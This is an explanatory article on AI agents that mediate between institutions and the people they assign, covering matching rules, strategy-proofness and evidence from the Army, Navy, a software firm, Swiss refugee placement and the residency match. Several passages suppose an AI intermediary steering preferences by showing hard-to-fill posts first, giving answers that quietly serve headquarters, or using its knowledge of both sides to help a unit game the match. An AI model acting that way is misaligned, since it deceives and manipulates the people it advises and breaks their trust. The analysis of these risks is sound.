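# AI intermediaries that serve both an institution and the people it assigns

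## The parties, their interests and the rules for matching people to posts

An AI intermediary is an AI agent that stands between an institution and the people it assigns to posts, and acts to some degree for both. An AI agent is software, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that can carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Armies post officers to regiments, school systems place pupils, hospitals take on trainee doctors and firms move staff between teams. Prices rarely determine who goes where in these settings. Someone has to collect people's preferences, weigh them against the institution's needs and draw up a list of assignments, and institutions have begun to hand parts of that work to AI.

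*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) starts from the economist Stephen Ross's 1973 definition of an agent as a party that acts for another, the principal, within some domain of decisions. An AI intermediary has at least two principals, whereas a personal assistant has one. Multi-principal alignment is the problem of making an AI act well for several principals whose aims differ.

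### Who wants what

The word "institution" covers two kinds of party, headquarters and units. Headquarters is the central office, such as an army's personnel command or a school district's main office. It is responsible for the whole institution, which includes keeping essential posts filled, placing scarce skills where they do most good, and keeping good people from resigning. Units are the parts that receive people, such as regiments, schools, hospital programmes and teams. Each unit wants strong people for itself, often at another unit's expense. The people assigned care about location, family, the work itself and what it may lead to.

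When an assignment involves three kinds of party, two of them can agree on a match that doesn't serve the third. The US Air Force runs an online marketplace in which officers and the owners of positions state their preferences about each other. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System*, Calkins, Graham and colleagues (2024) point out that officers may misjudge how a posting will develop them, that position owners may face long lists of candidates, and that both groups' preferences together may still not meet the Air Force's needs.

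Human intermediaries already work between institutions and the people they assign. *Officers* (Sherwood, 2024) describes two such roles in the US Army's marketplace for officers. Account managers argue for units when the Army decides which positions to fill, while talent managers help officers understand their options. Talent managers also oversee the assignment process, so they are not simply the officers' advocates. They are not allowed to tell an officer that a unit has ranked that officer first, or to tell a unit that an officer has ranked it first. This keeps them out of preference coordination, in which an officer and a unit privately agree to rank each other first, although officers and units can still talk to each other in interviews.

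An AI intermediary might do any of five jobs in such a system. It might collect preferences by asking people and units what they want and turning the answers into ranked lists. It might advise by suggesting posts or recommending how to rank them. It might do the matching itself. Afterwards, it might explain the result to someone who is unhappy with it. It might also handle appeals by reopening a case or passing it to a human.

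These jobs carry different risks. An agent that collects preferences can steer them, for instance by showing hard-to-fill posts first. In matching, the risk depends almost entirely on the agent's discretion, which ranges from none when a program applies a published rule to a great deal when an agent weighs cases one by one. An agent that explains results may be unable to give the true reason without breaching confidentiality, because that reason may lie in another person's preference list or in headquarters' private estimate of somebody's worth. An agent that hears appeals against its own matching has to judge its own decisions.

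### An ordinary case

Ben Kohlmann, the US Navy's assistant secretary for manpower and reserve affairs, has said that as a junior officer at Lemoore, California, he wanted to move to Virginia Beach, while a colleague in his squadron wanted to stay. The Navy's assignment system kept Kohlmann in California and sent the colleague to Virginia, according to his account, reported by the trade outlet MeriTalk.

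An AI assistant working only for Kohlmann would have had to find the best case for Virginia Beach and press it. If the colleague had also had an assistant, the two assistants would have agreed at once, since these facts present no conflict. But suppose the squadron in Virginia needed the colleague's particular training. Kohlmann's assistant could look for a way around that need, while an intermediary would have to judge whether it outweighed the two officers' wishes and whether to tell them about it. The intermediary would also need an answer if Kohlmann asked whether Virginia Beach was worth listing at all. "Probably not" might spare him a wasted choice, but it would also spare headquarters a complaint, and he would have no way to tell which consideration had produced the answer.

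Kohlmann hopes AI will bring decisions closer to sailors' needs "as long as we're meeting the overall mission". Most disagreement about AI intermediaries is about what should happen when that condition isn't met.

### What institutions have deployed

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an AI agent that decides who gets which post. Institutions have used AI for other tasks related to that decision.

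The best-known deployment is at the US Army's Human Resources Command, which manages assignments, promotions, benefits and records. *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the software company Salesforce announced that the Defense Department and the Command had approved its AI agents for work with sensitive but unclassified information. According to Salesforce's *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce to Deliver 24/7 AI-Powered Support* (2026), the agents will do administrative tasks: answering routine questions, summarising case histories, helping to route cases, and retrieving policy and career information from Army-approved sources. Complex or sensitive matters can still go to the Command's specialists, who "retain decision-making authority", but providing career information is already a small part of an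 adviser's job. Salesforce projects more than 55 million agent conversations a month at full scale, or about six for each of the 9.2 million people it expects to serve. This is a vendor's forecast and looks high.

The US Navy has gone further towards advice. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* (2026), an AI tool sends each sailor in a pilot a list of ten suggested jobs, based on the sailor's career path and preferences. Sailors need not accept any of them, and they then enter their preferences in an app. A couple of thousand people had taken part by April 2026. Military Times (2026) reported on Project Compass, a Navy effort in which staff combine a sailor's scattered records and, before the marketplace opens, use an algorithm to pair the sailor with the posts that the fleet most wants to fill. Both practices may well help sailors, but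 a sailor cannot tell from a suggestion alone whether it comes from what the sailor wants or from what the fleet is short of.

For four years, the Army has used algorithms to help determine which officers to invite before selection boards for promotion. MeriTalk reported that early versions wrongly excluded more than 30 officers in a year, and that retraining cut this to fewer than five. Officials are now exploring similar tools to find soldiers with particular skills for assignments. Hospitals have begun with shift scheduling. Open Minds' *Wellstar Health System Rolls Out The ‘Swift AI Scheduling Copilot’ Workforce Solution* describes one scheduling agent that covers 11 hospitals in Georgia and more than 8,000 nurses.

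Where software does produce the allocation, its designers may have good reason not to use AI. An official who helped to restructure a British government department describes such a system in *Can technology improve people’s experience of organisational change?* (2026). Human assessors scored the candidates. A fixed program then ranked candidates by score, broke ties first by the vacancy holder's preference and then by the candidates' own, allocated roles under agreed rules, and repeated the process until it could place nobody else. People decided unresolved cases and could overrule the program if they recorded a reason. The team chose this design over AI so that the same inputs would always give the same outputs and staff could trace every result to a written rule. The program cut days of work to seconds and avoided several errors made under the manual method. Its rules could not weigh one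 person's preference against another's need, and reviewers overruled it once for this reason, giving one candidate a second choice to free that candidate's first-choice role for someone who had no role.

### Three officers and three posts

An invented example illustrates the vocabulary of matching. Officers A, B and C are due to move, and posts X, Y and Z are vacant. Each post takes one person and belongs to a different unit, so its letter also stands for the unit.

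| Officer | Preference list | Outcome score at X | Outcome score at Y | Outcome score at Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, Y, Z | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | X, Z, Y | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | Y, X, Z | 7 | 6 | 4 |

| Post | Ranking of officers |
|---|---|
| X | B, A, C |
| Y | A, C, B |
| Z | A, B, C |

A preference list is the ranking of posts that a person submits, or the ranking of people that a unit submits. It may not be sincere. Some systems instead rank the people at a post by a priority, which is a published rule for who comes first, such as test score, seniority or distance from a school. The matching rules below treat preference lists and priorities alike. The important difference is that a unit can misstate whom it prefers but cannot easily misstate a published test score.

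The outcome score is the institution's estimate of how much a given person in a given post serves its goal. Here headquarters makes that estimate, which may differ from the units' preferences. Unit Y ranks B last, although headquarters thinks B would do more good at Y than either of the other two people would. A commander may value someone who fits the team, while headquarters considers a skill shortage across the whole force.

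A matching pairs people with posts, and its best-known test is stability. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, Gale and Shapley (2013, reprinted from 1962) call an assignment unstable if some applicant prefers another college to their own and that college prefers the applicant to someone it has admitted. When each post takes one person, M(i) is the post that person i receives and M(p) is the person at post p. The pair (i, p) blocks the matching if i prefers p to M(i) and p ranks i above M(p). A matching is stable if no pair blocks it and nobody on either side would rather be unmatched.

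A person has justified envy if they prefer another post to their own and rank higher for that post than someone assigned to it. If every post is full and everyone would accept any post, as in the example, a matching is stable exactly when nobody has justified envy.

Stability matters for two reasons. The first is practical, because a person and a unit who would both gain by leaving the scheme have a motive to leave. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, observes that an institution may be able to compel people to accept an outcome anyway, and recommends stability where there is no compulsion. This argument has less force in an army, which can give orders, than in a market for junior doctors, although officers can resign. The second reason is fairness. If a published priority puts someone first for a post and it goes to a person further down, the person passed over still has a complaint,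 even if ordered to accept the result.

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a post they like better by submitting a list other than their true one, whatever lists others submit. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every combination of lists, including foolish ones. Under such a rule, an AI that helps a person fill in the form can correctly recommend the true list without guessing what others will do.

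### Three matching rules

In deferred acceptance, a procedure introduced by Gale and Shapley, everyone first applies to the top post on their list. Each post provisionally holds the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Those rejected apply to their next choice, and each post keeps the best of its new applicants and those it already holds, rejecting the others. This repeats until nobody is left to apply, when the provisional places become final.

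In the example, A and B both apply to X, and C applies to Y. X holds B and rejects A. A then applies to Y, which ranks A above C, so Y holds A and rejects C. C applies to X, which rejects C because it ranks B higher, and then to Z, which has no other applicant. A is matched to Y, B to X and C to Z.

The outcome must be stable. A would rather have X, but A applied to X and lost to someone X ranks higher. The same is true of any post that a person prefers to their own, because they must have applied there and been turned away, and a post that has turned someone away only replaces the people it holds with people it ranks higher. The procedure must also end, since nobody applies to the same post twice.

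Gale and Shapley also proved that every applicant does at least as well under deferred acceptance as under any other stable matching. If the posts make the offers and people hold them, the posts get this advantage instead. Gale and Shapley had the students apply, and so favoured them, on the principle that "the colleges exist for the students rather than the other way around". Few generals would apply that principle to regiments and their officers. In the three-officer example, both versions give the same matching (A–Y, B–X, C–Z), which means that no other stable matching exists.

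Stability can also leave officers with posts they like less than ones they could have had. A matching is efficient for the people in it if no other matching would make one of them better off without making another worse off, and deferred acceptance does not guarantee this. Hoshino and colleagues note that about 5 per cent of students in New York City's school system could have had a school higher on their lists. The rule has spread nonetheless, and Roth's 2007 survey, *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, describes its use in labour-market clearinghouses in several countries and in school choice in Boston and New York.

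Immediate acceptance, which economists also call the Boston mechanism after the city's former school assignment system, changes one step. Posts still take their best applicants in each round, but every acceptance is final. In the example, B wins X in the first round and C, the only applicant, wins Y. Y is A's second choice, but it is gone before A can apply, so A ends up at Z. A has justified envy of C, because A prefers Y to Z and Y ranks A above C.

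If A instead lists Y first, A and C compete for Y in the first round and A wins. B again takes X, and C is left with Z. By not listing the true favourite first, A gets a second choice instead of a third. The rule is therefore not strategy-proof, which creates a problem for an adviser. If A asks an AI how to fill in the form, the answer that serves A best is to list Y first, but this leaves C worse off, and the same AI may also be advising C.

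Serial dictatorship is simpler than either. The institution fixes an order, by seniority, exam result or lottery, and each person in turn takes the post they like best among those that remain. No one gains by submitting a false list, because a person's list doesn't affect which posts remain when their turn comes, and a false one can only lead them to pick a post they like less. The result is also efficient for the people choosing, but it takes no account of how people are ranked at each post. If the order is A, B, C, officer A takes X, B takes Z and C takes Y. B then has justified envy, because B wanted X and ranks above A there. If every post ranks people in the same order and the institution uses that order for the turns, no one has justified envy, and deferred acceptance gives the same matching.

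### What no stable rule can do

Deferred acceptance is stable, and it is strategy-proof for the side that applies. It cannot also be strategy-proof for the units, because Roth proved that no stable matching rule makes honest reporting the best choice for everyone on both sides, whatever the others report.

No stable matching rule can always make honesty the best choice for every officer and post if each may leave partners off its list. Suppose officer D prefers post V and officer E prefers post W, while V prefers E and W prefers D. When everyone reports honestly, the rule must pick one of two stable matchings. One gives both officers their first choice (D–V, E–W) and the other gives both posts theirs (E–V, D–W). If the rule picks the officers' favourite, V can falsely list only E as acceptable. The only stable matching on the reported lists is then E–V, D–W, so V gets its first choice. If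 the rule picks the posts' favourite, D can gain in the same way by listing only V.

Roth's paper also shows that a stable rule can always protect one side from being hurt by honesty. But *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth 1985) showed that no stable rule makes honesty a dominant strategy for colleges when a college admits more than one student. Regiments and hospital programmes are in the same position as those colleges. Headquarters can promise its officers that an honest list will never hurt them, but it cannot make that promise to its units and keep the matching stable.

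The theorem means that for any stable rule there is some combination of lists under which someone would gain by lying, not that lying usually helps. A unit would ordinarily need to know a lot about everyone else's rankings to exploit this, and in most systems it does not. An AI intermediary that collects the lists from both sides has that knowledge. If it also advises a unit, it could work out when a shortened list would bring in a better officer. In those cases, advising the unit to rank honestly would help the officers and the scheme but hurt the unit.

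So far, headquarters' own interest has played no part in the matching, because none of the three rules uses outcome scores. Under deferred acceptance the officers' scores are 5, 6 and 4, a total of 15. Under immediate acceptance with honest lists they are 9, 6 and 6, a total of 21, but A's tactic of listing Y first reduces the total to 15. Fifteen is the lowest total among the six possible matchings. The only stable matching has this total, so headquarters cannot raise it without leaving at least one officer with justified envy.

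## The view that the institution's goal should decide

Headquarters could avoid that low total by ignoring the preference lists and choosing the matching with the highest total outcome score. In the example, this sends A to Z, B to Y and C to X, for a total of 24. A and B both get their last choice and have justified envy of C. On the view that the institution's goal should decide, this is still the right matching.

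If v(i, p) is the outcome score of person i in post p, the rule is to choose the matching M that maximizes the sum of v(i, M(i)) over all people. This is the assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, solves exactly. An AI intermediary that follows the rule works for headquarters. It may ask people what they want, but only because their answers help it predict who will do badly or leave.

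### Why an institution might claim the last word

Armies exist to defend a country and hospitals to treat patients. Citizens and patients don't submit preference lists, so the matching accounts for their interests only through the outcome score. For example, a remote clinic still has patients even if every doctor ranks it last. This is probably the best argument for letting the institution's goal decide, because you can accept it without believing that headquarters' convenience matters more than an officer's family.

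The institution also bears the consequences of the assignments. If a regiment lacks an engineer, nobody blames the engineer who preferred to go elsewhere. Wanting a post can also be poor evidence that someone would be useful in it. *Stable Matching on the Job?* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Xu and colleagues on civil servants who preferred jobs in their home states but received worse assessments there.

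Finally, headquarters can see effects on others that individuals ignore. Suppose a strong engineer would score 10 under an excellent manager and 8 under a weak one, while a weaker engineer would score 7 and 2. The strong engineer and the excellent manager are each other's best partners, and if they choose each other, the total is 12. Splitting them up raises the total to 15. Both judge their own work correctly, but they have no reason to count the five points the other engineer loses when they pair up.

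Some would add that people consent to this when they join. This argument has some force for career officers, who know they can be sent anywhere, but very little for conscripts, pupils or refugees.

### When dictating pays

Cowgill and colleagues built a model of this choice in which people can quit. A chief executive values a matching at the sum of its pair values, as in the rule above. Each worker and manager has a private value for each possible partner, and leaves if the match is worse than their alternative outside the firm. A pair that breaks up produces nothing. The executive knows the pair values but not the private ones, and cannot pay anyone extra to accept a particular match. The last assumption suits armies and school systems, which usually have fixed pay scales.

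The executive can dictate the matching with the highest total or let deferred acceptance work from everyone's lists. In the simplest version of the model, preferences are unrelated to pair values. Deferred acceptance then does no better for output than drawing a matching at random, but more of its pairs stay together. Dictating is at least as good when

V\* / V̄ ≥ R_DA / R̄

Here V\* is the highest total any matching can reach, and V̄ is the average total over all possible matchings. R_DA is the share of pairs the executive can expect to stay together under deferred acceptance, and R̄ is the share that would stay together if nobody consulted preferences. The left side measures how strongly output depends on who goes where, and the right side measures how much consulting preferences helps keep pairs together.

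If everyone is equally useful everywhere, the left side equals 1 and dictating cannot be the better choice. Dictating also loses its advantage if headquarters knows little about who is useful where. Better jobs elsewhere raise the right side, because more people then leave a match they dislike.

Cowgill and colleagues show that the problem can persist even if everyone cares about the institution's success. People who care only about the firm's total output still have to guess where everyone else will go, since the value of taking one post depends on who fills the others. They cannot write "Y, provided that B takes X" on a preference list. If people instead care about their own productivity, managers hoard strong workers whom other teams need more.

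The three-officer example shows how much quitting can matter. Suppose half of the officers who get their last choice leave, and the institution loses their value.

| Matching | Total score | Officers with their last choice | Expected total after departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–Z, B–Y, C–X | 24 | A, B | 15.5 |
| A–Z, B–X, C–Y | 21 | A | 16.5 |
| A–X, B–Y, C–Z | 18 | B, C | 12 |
| A–X, B–Z, C–Y | 17 | none | 17 |
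| A–Y, B–Z, C–X | 17 | none | 17 |
| A–Y, B–X, C–Z | 15 | C | 13 |

The 24-point matching, which had the highest score before departures were counted, falls to fourth place. The two 17-point matchings, which give nobody a last choice, now lead. This ranking depends on what share of the officers given their last choice leave. The 24-point matching stays ahead if that share is no more than 37.5 per cent, the 21-point matching is best between 37.5 and about 44 per cent, and the two 17-point matchings are best above that.

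In all of these cases, headquarters still wants only the highest score, and it considers an officer's wishes because they help predict whether the officer will stay. Under a minimum standard, headquarters compromises by accepting a lower score so that people can have more of what they want.

Using preferences as a forecast gives people a reason to misreport them. Suppose headquarters breaks the tie between the two 17-point matchings by sending C to X. If C had falsely listed X last, the expected total of that matching would have dropped to 13.5, and headquarters would have chosen the other one, which sends C to Y, C's true first choice. An AI that asks officers how they would feel about a posting will have the same problem once they work out what the question is for.

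### Evidence from one company

Cowgill and colleagues tested the trade-off with data from a Fortune 500 company that makes software for businesses. Its staff work on a team for a fixed term, typically about a year, then enter an internal market. The data cover 318 workers and 517 managers with openings. Both sides submitted confidential rankings, and the company matched them by deferred acceptance, with the workers proposing.

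The company's analysts had also built an outcome score for every possible pair. They used records of skills, experience and job requirements to predict results such as sales, engineering output and customer satisfaction, then adjusted the score with advice from senior executives. The researchers used these scores to compute the matching that executives would have liked best. The company never imposed this matching, so the researchers were comparing real assignments with calculated ones.

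The executives' matching had an average score of 0.80, 33 per cent above the 0.60 for random matchings within job categories. Deferred acceptance scored 0.63, or 5 per cent above random. But workers and managers ranked their partners under deferred acceptance about 38 percentiles higher on average than under the executives' matching, which they liked about as much as a random one. The executives' matching would have given 88 per cent of them a partner they had ranked joint last, against 6 per cent under deferred acceptance. The 88 per cent figure overstates how bad the matching was for them, because participants ranked only about a tenth of their options and every option they left out counted as joint last.

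The researchers also calculated what would have happened if all participants had ranked partners by the company's score for their own match. Deferred acceptance would then have produced matches 24 per cent more valuable than random ones. The gap between the market's 5 per cent and the executives' 33 per cent is 28 points, of which 19 arise because people wanted something other than the highest score in their own next job. The remaining 9 come from effects on others, because people seeking the highest score for themselves would sometimes have taken a partner who was more useful elsewhere. These effects account for only about a third of the gap, less than one would expect from the usual argument for central assignment.

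Workers tended to want jobs where they could practise skills they lacked, about 85 per cent of which would also have been useful to other employers. The company's score instead rewarded people for using skills they already had. Strong workers and strong managers also sought each other out, whereas the score favoured spreading them around, as in the example of the two engineers.

Telling people what the company preferred seems to have made little difference. The market's web application marked every possible match with a coloured icon showing its score, and the workforce knew what the icons meant, but the score still explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's first choices. Those choices might have differed more from the company's preferences without the icons, but an AI adviser that only displays the institution's view would probably not change many minds.

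Whether the company should have dictated matches depends on how many people would have left. If every pair formed by deferred acceptance had stayed together, dictating would still have produced more, on the measured averages, unless over a fifth of the dictated pairs had broken up. That is a large share, but the calculation leaves out the cost of hiring replacements and the lower effort of people who stay unhappily. Worry about replacement costs was one reason the company had adopted the market. Cowgill and colleagues decline to call either approach a mistake, and their data cannot show which was better because nobody experienced the dictated matching. A trial in the US Army has directly tested the effect of preferences on retention.

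### Managers do not stand in for headquarters

In these data, middle managers' rankings of workers did not reflect what the company wanted. Cowgill and colleagues simulated a draft in which managers took turns picking workers, and the average score was 0.63, the same as when workers took turns picking managers. The managers' first choices followed the company's score hardly more closely than the workers' first choices did.

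Workers and managers received company stock, which rewards the success of the whole firm, and bonuses of similar size for their own performance. The stock evidently did not give managers enough reason to give up a strong candidate for another team's benefit.

An AI intermediary told to "serve the institution" therefore needs guidance on whose instructions count. If it treats each commander's ranking as the army's preference, it will give up most of the gain that justified putting the institution first. In the three-officer example, the best matching for headquarters sends officer B to unit Y, which ranks B last. An intermediary that follows this view will have to disappoint units as well as officers, and explain the assignments to both.

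### Placing refugees by predicted employment

Refugee placement has provided the most serious test of assignment by outcome score. Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons by quota, and officials traditionally did this without estimating where each person would do best. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, by Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, proposed using past records to make that estimate. Their method became GeoMatch, a tool that recommends a location for each family or single refugee.

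The Swiss version uses a machine-learning model to predict, for each canton, what share of the next three years a refugee would spend in work, given facts such as age, sex, nationality, native language and family size. The program averages the predictions for the adults in a case, then looks for the placements that give the highest total predicted employment within the quotas for cantons and nationalities. Because refugees arrive one at a time, it also simulates future arrivals to avoid using up a scarce place that a later case will probably need more. A placement officer sees the recommendation and makes the decision.

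Early results came from back-tests, in which researchers applied the method to people officials had already placed and predicted how they would have fared elsewhere. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019), which developed the tool, reported that employment in the Swiss back-test would have risen from 15 to 26 per cent, a relative gain of 73 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Using Machine Learning To Help Refugees Succeed* (2023) put the projected gain for the United States at roughly 40 per cent.

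According to figures published by the news site Quartz, predicted employment rose from 20 to 61 per cent in Zug but fell from 15 to 7 per cent in Zurich and from 25 to 11 per cent in Neuchâtel. Officials in Zurich could reasonably have objected to a plan that was good for Switzerland as a whole. This conflict between a federal government and its cantons is the same as the one between headquarters and units.

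Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, followed 2,000 cases that the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration placed between January 2020 and June 2023. A random draw gave each case either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton picked at random from the available places. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which method had been used. The two groups had separate but identical quotas, so GeoMatch could not do well just by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

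Over three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3 per cent of months. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33, which only just excludes zero). The effect grew with time. In the 36th month, at least one adult was in work in 47.7 per cent of control cases, and GeoMatch added 5.2 points. For individual adults, the gain that month was 4.6 points, a little under half the 11 points the back-test had predicted.

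Part of the shortfall arose because the back-test had no nationality quotas and could rearrange a whole year's arrivals at once. The Swiss register also lacked information on education, work experience and knowledge of the local language. The pandemic probably contributed too, because the first models had learned from data that predated an abrupt change in the labour market. Among cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the main effect was 3.9 points, although the researchers had not specified that comparison in advance. Even the smaller average gain looks cheap, since Bansak and colleagues assume a running cost of 50 Swiss francs per adult and estimate net public savings of about 1,300 francs.

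The trial is good evidence that an institution can predict where people will do well and assign them accordingly. It is weaker evidence for putting the institution's goal above people's wishes, because it compared assignment by outcome score with random assignment. Neither method took account of refugees' preferences, which Swiss officials consider only in narrow cases, such as close family ties or health needs. The trial therefore does not show how either method would compare with asking refugees where they wanted to live.

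Such a tool also needs officials who will use it. Placement officers followed about 97 per cent of the recommendations in the trial. In an earlier Swiss experiment, summarised by J-PAL, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner gave employment caseworkers statistical advice on which programmes would suit their jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the advice, and it had no effect. One plausible explanation is that the placement officers were already used to distributing people by quota, while the caseworkers had their own opinions about people they had met.

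### What the score leaves out

The 33 per cent gain is open to the objection that it is circular, because it is measured by the same score that the executives' matching maximises. Cowgill and colleagues accept part of this objection and do not claim that the executives' priorities were correct, but they did check the score against later assessments of workers. A match score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 30-percentage-point rise in the share of required skills that the worker performed adequately or better. In simulations, dictating matches still detectably outperformed deferred acceptance when the score's correlation with true value was only 0.3, although the gain shrank as the score got noisier.

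GeoMatch is less open to the charge, since employers' records show whether somebody has a job, but someone still has to choose employment as the goal. According to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, finding the best outcome to aim for was one of the project's main challenges. The Swiss agency chose the number of months in work. By that measure, a refugee who spends three years washing dishes far from relatives counts as just as complete a success as one who spends three years practising medicine.

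People also know things that aren't in any register, such as a partner's job offer or a parent's illness. A defender of the institution's priority can answer that headquarters should ask, and that AI agents make it easy to question everyone at length. Headquarters can then include in the score anything that affects performance or the chance of leaving, though people may slant their answers.

The harder objection is that the rule ignores the wishes of people who will stay and work well wherever headquarters sends them, however strong those wishes are, because they don't help predict anything the institution cares about. In the Swiss trial, only 5.4 per cent of control cases had anyone living outside their first canton within three years, because the law restricts such moves. A refugee who is not allowed to leave the canton has nothing to bargain with, whereas a company using this rule would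 consider the wishes of a software engineer with three job offers because it fears losing the engineer. Critics have also objected that GeoMatch's placements are hard to contest.

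## The view that people's preferences should decide within published priorities

People who object to a placement have a better chance if they can point to a written rule. Market designers, the economists who study and build matching systems, think the institution should write its rules first. It would decide how many people each post takes, who is eligible and who has priority, and publish all of this before anyone submits their preferences. Those preferences would then determine who goes where within the published limits.

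Each post p has q_p places and a priority order π_p over the people eligible for it. The institution collects everyone's preference lists and runs the version of deferred acceptance in which people apply to posts. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2023), in *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process*, cite a theorem from the 1990s that explains the choice of this rule. Given a fixed priority order for each post, only this rule always meets four conditions: nobody receives a post they would refuse, no place stays empty while someone without a post wants it, nobody has justified envy, and nobody can gain by submitting a false list.

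An AI intermediary that follows this view has almost no competing considerations to weigh. It can help people work out what they want, run a fixed procedure, and tell a disappointed applicant that everyone who got the post had higher priority for it. Under deferred acceptance that explanation is always true, and the intermediary can give it without revealing anyone's preference list.

### Why leave the choice to people

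The argument starts from the premise that people know their own circumstances better than headquarters does. Roth and Peranson's *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* reports a version of it from a debate about matching new doctors to hospitals. Applicants may not be able to tell whether their first or second choice would train them better, but they know whether they would rather live in Seattle or Miami. A hospital may see little difference between its 7th and 17th candidates, so a switch that matters a great deal to an applicant can hardly matter to the hospital. This is a good reason to let people say where they want to be. It doesn't show that they know where they would be most useful, so headquarters has to account for usefulness in the priorities.

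Fixed rules also limit favouritism. An official who weighs cases one by one can nearly always find a reason to help a friend, and a language model could probably write a plausible reason for almost any assignment. A priority order that everyone saw beforehand is harder to bend. Roth and Peranson kept random numbers out of their algorithm for doctors, partly so that the same lists would always produce the same match. But officials may not disclose why they chose a published rule. According to Greenberg and colleagues, school officials in Seattle appear to have adopted immediate acceptance for a policy reason they did not discuss openly.

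The last premise is that applicants can safely report their true preferences under deferred acceptance. Officer A lost Y under immediate acceptance by asking for X first, but under deferred acceptance an ambitious first choice doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at lower choices. Kohlmann might have asked an AI assistant whether Virginia Beach was worth listing at all. Under deferred acceptance, if he could list as many posts as he liked, he should put it wherever he truly ranked it, however slim his chances. The same advice would suit his colleague, so one assistant could give it to both. Some applicants misreport their preferences even under such a rule, but they cannot gain by it.

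Boston's schools changed their assignment rule after parents complained about having to play a guessing game. In 2003 the economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proposed replacing the city's immediate acceptance rule with deferred acceptance, and the district did so in 2005. Greenberg and colleagues recount that the economists who worked with the district left the schools' priorities alone because interest groups had strong opinions about them. The economists could therefore argue for a safer rule without taking sides on which children should come first.

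### The residency match

American medicine provides the best-known evidence on who gains from such a change. The National Resident Matching Program places about 20,000 new doctors a year in hospital training posts. It began in the early 1950s, after hospitals had been signing up students as much as two years before the work started. For decades its algorithm was essentially deferred acceptance with the hospital programmes making the offers, so any advantage went to them. Elliott Peranson, the match's mathematical consultant, acknowledged this in a 1975 reply to David Gale. The letter became public only in 2007, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's blog post *The Match, Part 3* (2020).

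By 1995 many students believed the match worked against them, and some were discussing how to manipulate it. The American Medical Student Association, the consumer group Public Citizen and the student section of the American Medical Association called for a new algorithm or more accurate advice to applicants. The match's board commissioned Roth and Peranson to design a version in which applicants propose and compare it with the old one.

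Roth and Peranson could not simply reverse the old algorithm, because some applicants needed linked posts. About 4 per cent took part as couples who wanted jobs near each other, and 8 to 12 per cent submitted extra lists for a first-year post to go with a second-year one. With such links, a stable matching may not exist. If one partner loses a place, the other may have to give one up, and the hospital they leave may already have rejected somebody it now wants back. The new algorithm adds applicants one at a time, and each applies down their list until a programme provisionally accepts them. Anyone they displace then applies further down their own list. When a withdrawal leaves a place empty, the algorithm finds applicants who would prefer it and lets them apply again. Roth and Peranson added couples after single applicants because this order caused the fewest endless loops in trials, and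 they found a stable matching every time.

Roth and Peranson (1997) then ran both algorithms on the lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996, and reported in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm* that fewer than one applicant in 1,000 would have received a different match. The yearly counts add up to 91 people out of roughly 111,000. Sixty-five of them would have done better with applicants proposing and 26 worse, and more than half would have moved by only one place on their lists. The losses came from the linked posts. A doctor who moved to a better second-year post might also need a new first-year post, and could push someone else out of it.

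The two algorithms gave such similar results because there was usually little choice between stable matchings. A choice exists only when preferences form a loop, as with officers D and E, who each wanted the post that preferred the other. Such loops seem to be rare when applicants can interview at only a few programmes. In simulations with 1,000 applicants who ranked every post and had unrelated tastes, over 90 per cent got different posts under the two algorithms. When applicants listed 15 programmes each in a market of more than 10,000, fewer than 0.1 per cent did. Shared opinions reduce the difference further. If all the hospitals agree on the best doctors and all the doctors agree on the best hospitals, there is only one stable matching.

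If applicants had already been manipulating their lists, the real lists might have understated the difference between the old and new algorithms. But the difference was about as small in the simulations, where all applicants reported their preferences honestly. In any of the five years, at most 22 real applicants could have gained by shortening their lists under the old algorithm, and at most nine under the new one. Anyone who cut too many programmes would have ended up with no post.

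The board voted for the new algorithm in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998. Student groups had lobbied hard for it, and many people in the debate thought the change would matter a lot to the few applicants affected and little to the hospitals. But if nearly everyone gets the same post whichever side proposes, the rankings determine almost every placement, and hospitals still submit one of the two sets of rankings.

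### How cadets could buy priority

The US Army's system for assigning cadets to branches, such as infantry, aviation or engineers, is closer to the market designers' ideal. The Army sets the priorities by rule, and before cadets submit their lists, they know how each branch has rated them. West Point and the Reserve Officer Training Corps, which have separate assignment systems, supply about 70 per cent of new officers. Greenberg and colleagues identify four objectives behind reforms to these systems since 2006: respecting merit, keeping officers longer, matching talent to branches and strengthening cadets' trust.

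Until 2006 West Point assigned cadets to Army branches by serial dictatorship, meaning that cadets chose in order of a merit list based on academic, physical and military performance. Through the late 1970s they chose in person in an auditorium. In 2006 the Army, worried about junior officers leaving, began to let cadets offer three more years of service in return for higher priority. For a quarter of the places in each branch, volunteers came ahead of everyone else. From 2012 branches also rated cadets as high, medium or low. For the Class of 2020 these ratings became part of the priorities, and volunteering moved a cadet ahead only of others with the same rating.

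The Army had little time to combine all this, and it kept the old form, on which cadets ranked branches and separately marked those for which they would serve longer. For each branch, the new algorithm raised volunteers' priority for every place. It assigned branches by deferred acceptance, then decided who owed the extra years. It gave them to the volunteers with the lowest priority first and stopped once a quarter of the branch's new cadets owed them.

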